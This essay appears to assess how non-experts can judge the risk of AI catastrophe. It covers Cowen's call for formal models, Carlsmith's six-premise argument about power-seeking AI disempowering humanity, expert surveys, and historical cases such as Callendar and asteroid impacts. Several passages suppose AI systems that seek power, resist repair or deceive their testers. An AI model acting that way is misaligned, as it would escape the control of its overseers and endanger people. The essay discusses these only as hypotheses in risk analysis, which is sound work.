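The economist Tyler Cowen makes the objection more specific by asking why people who fear AI catastrophe haven't produced a formal model of it, of the kind scientists publish in journals. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote a paper arguing that natural selection would probably favor AIs over humans, and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen wrote in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, which he co-writes, that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found his own paper so forceful. He asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them.

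Cowen suggested that the paper include two simple assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so for a while AIs should evolve to please us. The second is that people can reward AIs for good work, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. Economists already have a theory of such contracts. He thought the paper hardly dealt with either assumption, and that its discussion of incentives relied on odd anecdotes, one of them probably false. He also asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent person announces a figure above 80%.

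In May, Cowen repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk. He said that nobody had produced a single model in about twenty years of serious discussion, and that people worried about AI risk should join scientific discourse. According to the episode description, which he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he also thought they were too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, linked to a prediction market on whether he would publicly acknowledge such a model by October 15.

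That October he did welcome one, writing in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". The model came from the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), whose *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* describes competing firms that use AI to make things, including more AI. Some machines distort production in favor of making more machines, and these can displace the machines that do useful work. Unless people can see perfectly what the machines are doing, any efficient arrangement is unstable, and the only stable outcome under competition reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels.

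Cowen questioned the model's assumptions in his response. The model assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, but rising costs might slow the machines' spread. The humans' only defense seemed to be destroying a bad machine if they detected it, when offering it a good contract might work better. Cowen had been asking for this sort of conversation, and it was more precise than most of the debate about AI risk.

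But it also shows that the lack of a model had been weak evidence against the danger. By Bayes's rule, if a missing model is evidence against the danger, finding one must be evidence for it. Cowen gave no sign of being more alarmed in October than in April, and he was probably right not to be, because a skilled economist can build a model in which AI ruins us, or one in which it doesn't, by choosing different assumptions.

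### Replies about models

Many people replied that models already existed outside journals. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world, by comparing the computation needed to train it with that used in biology. Tom Davidson had modeled how quickly AI might go from doing some human work to doing all of it, and David Roodman had modeled explosive economic growth. These were serious quantitative efforts, so Cowen was wrong if he meant nobody had modeled anything relevant. But they mostly concern when and how fast powerful AI will arrive, and Cowen could fairly answer that he had asked whether it would kill us.

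Others doubted that the question suits a formal model. In a reply to the forum post about Cowen's challenge, one commenter imagines someone asking, ten million years ago, for a model of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. Seeing the danger would have required a speculative story in which the chimpanzees' descendants invent weapons.

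The example shows that a real danger can lack a testable model, but we chose it knowing how it ended. Somebody ten million years ago could have told similar stories about parrots. A person who heard all these stories could not have reliably picked out the true one, and so would have had no good reason to be 80% sure of it.

Defenders also pointed out that physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody demands an equation for whether a government will decide to build a bomb. We ask specialists in international relations about that. This division of labor is reasonable where specialists exist, but with AI catastrophe, the parts that don't suit a model are often the parts that no expert community owns.

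### Is uncertainty a reason to relax?

In March 2023 Cowen had given a broader reason for calm. He wrote that no one foresaw the effects of the printing press when it first appeared, and no one can foresee AI's. He argued that people grow more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society will hold together. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that we should "take the plunge".

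Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cowen was arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander's counterexample was astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We'd have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that comforting.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander replied that the estimate depends on what you compare AI with. None of about a hundred major inventions has wiped us out, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counted about a dozen cases in which a smarter species replaced the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100%. Biologists might dispute the second count, but he was using it to show how easily one can find a comparison that gives the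 answer one wants. Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one possibility among many. By that reasoning, we could make the starship safer by thinking of more things it might do.

Alexander also considered the rule that we should assume a danger is zero until someone proves otherwise. He recalled doctors early in the coronavirus outbreak saying there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied whether it did, but the doctors treated the lack of evidence as if researchers had looked and found none.

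Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make us safe, but his own rule is unreliable too. He says that if you're totally uncertain whether a statement is true, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance. But you could be equally ignorant about whether bloxors are purple, green or orange, and you can't give each color 50%. The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, which was his own complaint about the starship. He doesn't use the rule for AI, where he puts the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about it a lot, so the case for that number has to come from his arguments about AI.

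Cowen's point about pessimism is still a reason to be cautious about trusting one's own reasoning. If people who spend months on stories of disaster tend to become gloomier whatever the truth, their gloom is weaker evidence than it feels. An outsider who has reached 50% should therefore move back toward their starting estimate, though Cowen's point doesn't show that this estimate should have been near zero.

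Cowen has a better argument from silence about economic growth. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that interest rates and stock prices looked startlingly normal, and that growth experts such as Chad Jones weren't predicting super rapid growth. This case meets Goldberg's conditions quite well, since traders are paid to look for changes in growth and anyone can read the prices. Extinction meets them less well, because a trader who correctly predicted it wouldn't live to profit. Experts who have been silent may also speak up later. The Cato Institute's *AI must we act now* discusses a 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, signed by hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures, including Cowen. Anyone who had relied on economists' lack of excitement about AI should have revised their view.

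### AI 2027 and peer review

Cowen returned to his challenge in 2025. That April, a small group of forecasters, including Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. A blogger called titotal then published a detailed critique of the model behind its timeline. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen quoted the critique at length and said it vindicated his view that talk of AI doom needs "traditional peer review and formal modeling".

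The model projected the length of tasks that AI systems would be able to complete. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of that length comes faster than the one before. Such a curve can reach infinity on a fixed date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a period ten times as long as the first one takes. Titotal complained that the curve would reach infinity within a couple of years even if today's AI could manage only tasks lasting nanoseconds. A simple alternative curve fitted the past data just as well but gave very different predictions. The forecasters had also shown the public a curve that didn't seem to be the one in their model.

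These are serious faults in an argument for a particular date. They don't show that the date was wrong, since a flawed model can still produce an accurate forecast, and they have little bearing on whether powerful AI would be dangerous once it arrived.

The episode supports Cowen's demand for modeling more than his demand for peer review. *AI 2027* had a formal model, so a critic could find specific mistakes in it, and he found them within about three months without a journal's help. Referees might have caught them before the public saw the forecast, which would have been better. The blogger dynomight doubts this in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*. He says that people who write for journals use arcane language, hide every flaw and take ten times as long, and that unpaid, distracted reviewers then give their work a quick look. That's a caricature, but researchers who want peer review can't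 always get it, as Growiec found after seven desk rejections.

Cowen also applies his standard to people other than those who fear AI. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, quotes a similar challenge to the writer Alex Epstein, who thinks fears of a climate apocalypse are overblown, to publish his view using actual models and see if it survives peer review. That is a fair request to make of anyone who wants others to accept a confident number, especially if they want governments to act on it. Hendrycks's 80% needed more support than a verbal argument could give. But a missing paper is poor evidence that the danger is small, because hardly anyone had a reason to write it and few journal editors wanted to publish it.

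Journals may soon matter less in challenging such claims. Cowen (2026) predicts in *When will the research paper disappear in economics?* that the fixed research paper will become obsolete because anyone will be able to use AI to alter and improve a published one. He notes that AI tools can already assess a paper's quality. An outsider with a model of AI catastrophe can now have AI criticize its assumptions in an afternoon, without waiting for an editor to take an interest.

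## Splitting the question into parts that established fields do own

One part of the argument about AI catastrophe is whether a computer could do as much calculation as a human brain. Neuroscientists and computer engineers can help answer that, and they could have helped in 2012. So even if no expert community owned the whole question, established fields owned some of its parts, and an outsider who ignored those fields was throwing away good evidence. This may be the best reply to the claim that a lack of experts entitles us to trust our own reasoning. Gregory Lewis advised looking for remaining experts who understand the whole question, but people who understand only one part can help too.

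### Trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question *hybridized* if answering it well takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. The cause of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs is an example, because it involves paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An *epistemic trespasser* is competent in one field but passes judgment in another where they aren't. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace activism, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested this and found he was wrong.

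The question of AI catastrophe spans so many fields that nearly everyone with an opinion on it is trespassing, or judging matters outside their expertise. Dan Hendrycks, who is not a biologist, argued from natural selection, and Tyler Cowen, who is not an AI researcher, answered him. A professor of machine learning knows how to train a neural network but may know little about how governments behave in an arms race. Ballantyne writes mainly about scholars who venture outside their own fields, but an outsider with no relevant training has even more reason to worry about trespassing.

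He considers three excuses. Trespassers might say that the other field has nothing useful to offer (as most of us would say of astrology), that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He thinks they are rarely justified in saying any of these.

Skills do sometimes carry over. In one experiment, boys at a Cincinnati elementary school fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But when other researchers told middle school students that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 said it was easy because he only had to add. Someone who is good at finding flaws in arguments can't tell just by thinking about it whether they are applying that skill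 well or misapplying it when they turn to AI. Ballantyne would want to see a record of good judgment in the new field, and nobody has such a record on human extinction.

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, gives a different account, in which trespassers abuse the authority that comes with being an expert and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it. Stephen Hawking's warning about AI got attention partly because he was a great physicist, which didn't make him an authority on AI. A famous AI researcher who tells the public not to worry may also be relying on a reputation earned elsewhere, at least for the parts of the question that concern economics or war. DiPaolo's complaint mostly doesn't apply to an unknown blogger, who has no such authority to abuse, but Ballantyne's does, because the blogger still lacks the evidence and skills.

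Levy and Varley are less strict. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that trespassers can claim relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but must also know how and to whom to defer. It can also be unclear who is trespassing on whom. Ballantyne mentions philosophers of religion who think the biologist Richard Dawkins has wandered onto their subject. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply on the blog Noahpinion, questions why those philosophers own the subject rather than clergy or sociologists. AI researchers have a similarly doubtful claim to AI catastrophe, since working in the nearest field doesn't make them experts on all of it.

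Ballantyne sees two good ways to stop trespassing. You can learn the other field, or you can give up confident answers to the whole question and answer only the parts that belong to your own field. He allows experts to answer conditionally, in the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". An economist can estimate what would happen to wages if machines did all human work without knowing whether they ever will. So an outsider could divide the question about AI into conditional parts and take each part to whoever knows most about it.

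### Matching the parts to fields

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky roughly split the question of when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world into parts that established fields can address. AI researchers and historians of AI can judge whether AI is getting more impressive. Comparing AI models with brains also takes neuroscientists, and comparing them with animals takes people who study animal behavior. AI researchers can use some curve-fitting to estimate what it would cost to train a much larger system. Philosophers and probability theorists can say what to expect if all you know is how long people have been trying and how much effort they have put in. Growth economists and economic historians can judge whether the economy might suddenly speed up, and historians can check how badly people have overhyped AI before. Many of the reports Karnofsky relied on came from Open Philanthropy,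 a funder he was helping to run at the time.

Open Philanthropy also paid for outside reviews. Machine learning researchers reviewed the report that compared AI training with biology, economists reviewed one on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability reviewed the one based on minimal information. Neuroscientists reviewed a report on the brain's computing power by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. Nobody reviewed the report on past AI forecasts or one that projected economic history forward. Karnofsky says that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but that none of their objections seemed to show that the reports contradicted a clear consensus.

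This is much better than one person's reading of the arguments, although the organization that wanted the answer also commissioned the reviews. But the biological comparison gave about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, while the minimal-information estimate gave 20%. Karnofsky settled on about two-thirds. He had reasons for treating the lower figure as a check on the burden of proof rather than a full forecast, but no field's experts could tell him how much weight it deserved.

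### Carlsmith's six premises

Karnofsky's list is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then working at Open Philanthropy, divided up the question of whether it would be dangerous. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

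| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI researchers, and people who study the cost of computing |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economists and AI engineers |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | AI researchers in part, and people who study how companies handle risky products |
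| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Safety engineers and political scientists in part |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | No field |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | Moral philosophers |

The right-hand column is a rough judgment and isn't Carlsmith's. Safety engineers know a lot about accidents in chemical plants, for example, but those accidents don't involve a system that resists being repaired. Military historians know how people have seized power from other people, which helps somewhat with the fifth premise but leaves out most of what would be new in that case.

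The arithmetic is right:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, and he said he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He warned readers not to rely on these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were worried about it, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

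The experts can help most with the first two premises, but these affect the answer less than the fifth does. If AI researchers and economists convinced you that both were certain, the total would rise from 5% to about 10%. Changing the fifth premise from 40% to 10% would lower the original total to 1.3%, and changing it to 90% would raise it to 11.6%. So someone could consult every relevant field and still have to estimate the fifth premise on their own.

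Open Philanthropy also asked for reviews of this report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the public ones, which came from several philosophers, an academic computer scientist, a software engineer on an AI research team, and people already working on AI risk. An economist wrote one but didn't want it published. In 2023 Carlsmith added reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments. The reviewers gave their own probabilities along with their objections. This criticism is useful, but it isn't quite the same as taking each premise to the people who know most about it.

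### What AI researchers say

AI researchers ought to know most about the first premise. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do various things, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Grace asked in two ways when machines could outdo people at everything. The researchers' median answer was 2061 for when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 for when the same would be possible for every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been close.

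In 2022 Grace repeated the survey, with about 740 replies and a 17% response rate. The survey review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median for the version about tasks was 2060 that year and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 survey, the third, had 2,778 respondents, but its two wordings still produced medians 69 years apart, and a bigger sample doesn't help if people are making up an answer on the spot.

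The 2023 survey also asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Journalists reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American ran an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The news reports were a little imprecise, since the question also covers humanity losing control without dying out, and half of the respondents gave 5% or less. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave much higher probabilities.

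The results also depend on who chooses to answer. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered almost the same question before the event began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence than the survey's size suggests, because thousands of researchers were judging the whole argument when their expertise covers only parts of it, which is trespassing by Ballantyne's standard. Their answers do show that the worry was common in the field by 2023, which an outsider couldn't have said in 2012.

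More recent surveys suggest the worry has had an effect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favor that policy because of job losses or misuse, without expecting a catastrophe.

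For timing, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AI that could beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

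The dates in these forecasts may well be too late, since experts have recently tended to underestimate AI. On a hard programming benchmark, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after that survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

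Grace's 2022 survey had the same problem, though her 2016 one didn't. By Alexander's count, the researchers in 2016 dated six milestones too early and six too late. But AI passed nine of the 2022 survey's milestones sooner than the experts expected, and the experts had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had happened before the survey. An AI had already beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median answer was that AI wouldn't be good enough to win the tournament until 2027.

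Researchers who build AI systems aren't necessarily good at predicting AI's progress, because forecasting is a separate skill. Karnofsky compares relying on their forecasts to asking solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change. An outsider can still learn a lot from AI researchers about what current systems do and why they fail. The recent forecasting errors are a reason to expect progress sooner than the experts' median date.

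### Would the economy explode?

Economists own another part: what would happen to growth if AI could do most human work. In its reports, Open Philanthropy defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the whole world. At 30%, the economy doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is roughly the rate we are used to.

The case for explosive growth is that workers are normally the one thing an economy can't quickly make more of. If AI can do their jobs, a company can spend its profits on more AI workers, who produce more profits, and some of them can do research that makes the next AI workers better. The Open Philanthropy report that projected economic history forward implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The report that the economists reviewed concluded only that there was no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative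 AI this century, and that on one plausible view such AI would lead to explosive growth.

Skeptical economists point to bottlenecks. Imagine that making a product takes ten equally long steps, done in sequence, and AI makes nine of them instant. Output can rise tenfold, but after that it grows only as fast as people can speed up the tenth step. That step might be a clinical trial, a building permit or a customer who wants to talk to a human. So the dispute is mostly about whether any such steps will remain and how quickly people can get around them. Economists have good tools for analyzing this, but they need AI researchers to tell them what the machines will be able to do, and those researchers disagree.

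The 2026 panel was also divided. On average, experts put a 35% chance on AI's effect by 2040 being comparable to electricity's, 24% on it being more like agriculture's, and 11% on it being as important as the rise of humans. An effect like electricity's is compatible with the skeptics' view, because electricity transformed people's lives without making the world economy grow by anything like 30% a year.

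Faster growth would give companies stronger reasons to build powerful AI and leave people less time to react if something went wrong, so it bears on Carlsmith's second, fourth and fifth premises. None of this shows whether AI would be dangerous, though. An economist who expects ordinary growth gives us some reason to think the danger is further off, but doesn't show that we could control powerful AI.

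### How many steps?

Multiplying the probabilities of the parts can mislead even when each number is good. People rarely like to say that anything is more than 80% likely. If they give 80% to each of six steps, the product is 26%, and if they divide the same argument into twelve steps at 80% each, it falls to 7%. Dividing an argument finely enough can make almost any conclusion look unlikely, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

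Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a version with three premises, which came to 4.6%. He didn't think that was much of a check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six. There is no standard way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground but has a separate step in which some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Using fewer steps isn't automatically safer, because one large step can hide several things that all have to happen.

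### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approached the problem from the other side in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by listing ways in which humanity might survive. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, sets out their model and criticizes it. AI might never become extremely powerful because the science is too hard (T), or because people ban the research (C). If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us (A), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (O). They treat these as layers of protection, so humanity is doomed only if all four fail:

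P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C, given not T) × P(not A, given not T or C) × P(not O, given not T, C or A)

Here "not T or C" means that both T and C have failed, and the longer list works the same way. If you have no idea about any of the layers and give each a 50% chance of failing, the answer is 6.25%.

Grossi argues that even someone this ignorant should get a higher number. The best way to oversee a very powerful AI might be to use another AI, which works only if that other AI is aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods depend on this, then once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25%. The probability of doom rises to 9.4%, a 50% increase (Grossi mistakenly says about 33%). If the methods are instead equally likely to depend on alignment, on a successful ban, or on neither, the probability becomes 10.4%.

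This doesn't reveal a mistake in the formula, because the last 50% was already supposed to be estimated on the assumption that everything else had failed. But Grossi shows how easily someone could forget that assumption. An expert on oversight who is asked how likely it is to work will probably think about the normal case, in which some AI systems are trustworthy.

The list of layers may also be incomplete. Adding a fifth for "other survival stories", also with a 50% chance of failing, halves the answer to 3.1%. If that fifth layer is really four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the answer is 0.4%. So a person who knows nothing can arrive at 10% or 0.4% depending on how they draw up the list. They could do even worse by listing four things that must all go *right* for us to survive, which at 50% each would put doom at about 94%.

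These calculations are a good argument against filling gaps with 50%. They are less of a problem for Carlsmith, who gave reasons for each of his numbers. But his fifth premise rests on judgment rather than on the findings of any field.

### Putting the parts back together

Grossi also points out that trying to use one layer can weaken another. After nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power slowed research, which may have left us with older and less safe reactors. Similarly, a ban on AI research might keep safety researchers out of the field for years and then fail, so that a powerful AI arrives when few people know how to control it. A political scientist could estimate the ban's chances of success and an engineer could estimate the chances of oversight, but both might miss that the ban affects oversight.

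Good specialists can therefore give good answers that add up to a bad one. Suppose an outsider asks three of them about three steps toward catastrophe. Whether each step happens depends heavily on one hidden fact, say whether advanced AI can deceive the people who test it. There's a 25% chance that it can, in which case each step has an 80% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. These are invented numbers. Each specialist works out the probability of their own step correctly:

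0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 27.5%

The outsider multiplies the three answers and gets about 2%. But the steps tend to happen together, so the right calculation is

0.25 × 0.80³ + 0.75 × 0.10³ ≈ 12.9%

The outsider's answer is too low by a factor of six, although every specialist was right. The banks' risk managers left the same kind of gap before 2008.

Carlsmith's method avoids the mistake in principle, because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The outsider could do the same by asking the second specialist to assume that the first step had happened. But Carlsmith admits that this is hard to imagine properly, and the second specialist would also need to understand what the first step would reveal about AI. The conditional question often mixes fields more than the original one does.

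Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that we never do it alone. A colleague from the other field can say whether an answer sounds right, though an outsider may struggle to tell whether that colleague is typical of the field. If the three specialists talked to each other, they might discover that they were all worried about deception. Each could then give one number for the case in which AI can fool its testers and another for the case in which it can't, but somebody would still have to supply the 25%.

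## Catastrophic risks that outsiders raised before any field owned them

Sometimes one person combines parts of a question from several fields and announces something about the whole world that none of those fields had noticed. Global warming, asteroid impacts and nuclear winter all became scientific topics more or less this way. These cases are weaker evidence for trusting outsiders than they seem, mainly because a person can be right that a question deserves study and still be wrong about the answer.

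Someone who insists that a bridge needs inspecting can be right even if the inspector finds no cracks, as long as a crack was likely enough, given what people knew at the time, to justify the inspection. But if there were no cracks, the episode is no evidence that this person can judge bridges.

### The steam engineer

Guy Callendar never trained as a meteorologist. He earned a certificate in mechanics and mathematics in London in 1922, then researched the physics of steam for his father, a well-known physicist. After his father died in 1930, he continued this research and began collecting information on weather and climate, according to Physics Today's *Guy Callendar*.

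Callendar published *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* in the journal of the Royal Meteorological Society in 1938. He estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, and that about three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this should be warming the world by 0.003°C a year. He also averaged the records of 147 weather stations and found that the land had been warming about twice that fast.

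The evidence was spread across several fields. Meteorologists kept the temperature records, physicists measured how gases absorb infrared radiation, and chemists had sampled the air. John Tyndall had shown by experiment in 1861 that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and Svante Arrhenius had estimated in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet. One reviewer of Fleming's biography *The Callendar Effect* thought Tyndall, Arrhenius and Joseph Fourier deserved the credit for the theory of carbon dioxide warming. But scientists had since come to doubt the theory, partly because water vapor seemed to absorb much of the same radiation already.

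The society printed its members' comments along with the paper. Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* recounts that Sir George Simpson, who would soon head the society, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". He also complained that non-meteorologists didn't realize you can't work out the temperature of the atmosphere from radiation alone, since moving air carries heat too. Others questioned the old measurements of carbon dioxide and Callendar's radiation physics. One asked for more detail on how carbon moves between the air, the ocean and the rest of the planet. Callendar replied that he hadn't had room for his thoughts on this, which were eight times as long as the rest of the paper.

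These were mostly fair criticisms, but his temperatures have held up very well. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared them with a modern reconstruction that uses more than 2,000 stations by 1935. The two series have a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. His other figures have aged less evenly, as Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) explain in *The Sky is Rising!*:

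| | Callendar in 1938 | Modern view |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air in 1900 and 1935 | A measurable rise | Ice cores give very similar values |
| Share of emissions that stays in the air | 75% | About 50% |
| Time the ocean takes to turn over | 2,000 to 5,000 years | About 1,000 years |
| Future emissions | Constant | They grew exponentially |
| Warming up to 1935 | Largely caused by carbon dioxide | Not clearly distinguishable from natural variation |

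Callendar assumed constant emissions, so he expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to take roughly a thousand years to double. It is already about 50% above its preindustrial level.

Scientists largely dismissed Callendar's explanation until they had better measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Callendar himself analyzed such measurements in 1941, and the physicist Gilbert Plass did so in 1956. The evidence that revived the theory thus came about 18 years after Callendar proposed it. The warming took even longer to become clear. Archer and Pierrehumbert date the rise of human influence above natural variability to the 1970s, some forty years after Callendar thought he had seen it.

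Simpson was partly right. Natural causes, including a recovery from large volcanic eruptions, probably contributed substantially to the warming before 1935, and the close match between carbon dioxide and temperature was partly a coincidence. Hawkins and Jones suggest that Callendar was slightly lucky, because the extra warming made the trend easier to detect. But carbon dioxide does warm the planet, so anyone who deferred to Simpson in 1938 would have been wrong about the more important point.

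Callendar is also an odd model for people who warn of catastrophe, because he expected burning fossil fuel to benefit humanity. He thought it would let farmers grow crops further north and delay "the return of the deadly glaciers" indefinitely. He was right that the question mattered and about the direction of the effect, but wrong about how fast it would grow and whether it would be beneficial.

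He was an outsider to meteorology, though he knew a lot about heat and gases from years of work on the physics of steam. The question was only partly unowned, because meteorologists already thought that carbon dioxide probably couldn't change the climate. In Gregory Lewis's terms, this looks more like an error by existing experts than an absence of experts. Experts were absent on the carbon cycle, where nobody had properly worked out how much of our emissions the ocean would absorb.

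### The physicist, the geologist and the dinosaurs

Concern about asteroid impacts grew out of research into the extinction of the dinosaurs. Walter Alvarez, a geologist, was studying a thin layer of clay from the time when they died out. His father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested measuring the iridium in it, since iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. Working with two nuclear chemists, they found far more iridium than they expected. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometers across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight, which killed plants and left the dinosaurs to starve.

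Paleontologists and geologists already had theories of the extinction, and many scoffed at the idea that an asteroid caused it, according to Weart (2004) in *The Discovery of Global Warming*. Their predecessors had spent the nineteenth century replacing explanations based on sudden catastrophes, which some people associated with Noah's Flood, with ones based on slow change over millions of years, so an asteroid looked like a step backward. Some geologists accepted that something had gone badly wrong with the atmosphere, but blamed a huge series of volcanic eruptions.

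Climate scientists were more receptive. Stephen Schneider, who was studying how smoke and smog cool the air, heard Luis Alvarez lecture in 1979 and commented from the audience that such a cloud could sharply cool the land. Later calculations put the drop at up to 40°C over the continents, lasting up to a year.

Geological evidence settled most of the argument quickly, even though the asteroid claim had offended two disciplines. Geologists found the same strange layer around the world, and the older theories couldn't explain it. Weart says that by the late 1980s nearly every scientist accepted that an asteroid strike had caused the extinction, perhaps with help from volcanoes. Around 1990 researchers also identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

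But the Alvarezes had explained an extinction, which is different from estimating the danger to people alive today. If an asteroid of that size hits once every 66 million years, the chance in any one century is

100 / 66,000,000 ≈ 1.5 in a million

Most of the present danger comes from smaller asteroids, which hit far more often. Planetary scientists could estimate the impact rate from craters on the Moon and counts of asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. Gene Shoemaker, a geologist known for studying craters, led a NASA workshop on the subject in 1981. In 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century that an object roughly 2 kilometers across would hit the Earth and kill a large share of its population.

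By then Congress had asked NASA to look into the problem. In 1992 a NASA group proposed a network of telescopes called the Spaceguard Survey, after a system in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. In July 1994 the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some of them about as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The collisions were weak evidence of how often the Earth gets hit, because Jupiter is a much bigger target with much stronger gravity. But they made it hard to keep treating impacts as events of the distant past, and politicians pressed NASA for a plan.

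In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometer within ten years, and reached it slightly late. By 2025 astronomers had found about 95% of them, and none of these was on course to hit Earth in the next century. They had found less than half of those larger than 140 meters, which could destroy a region, although Congress had asked for 90% by 2020.

If the undiscovered 5% are no more dangerous than the rest were thought to be before the survey, and we ignore comets, the chance of a civilization-threatening impact has fallen from about 1 in 10,000 per century to about 1 in 200,000. The people who called for the survey were right, and its main result was reassuring.

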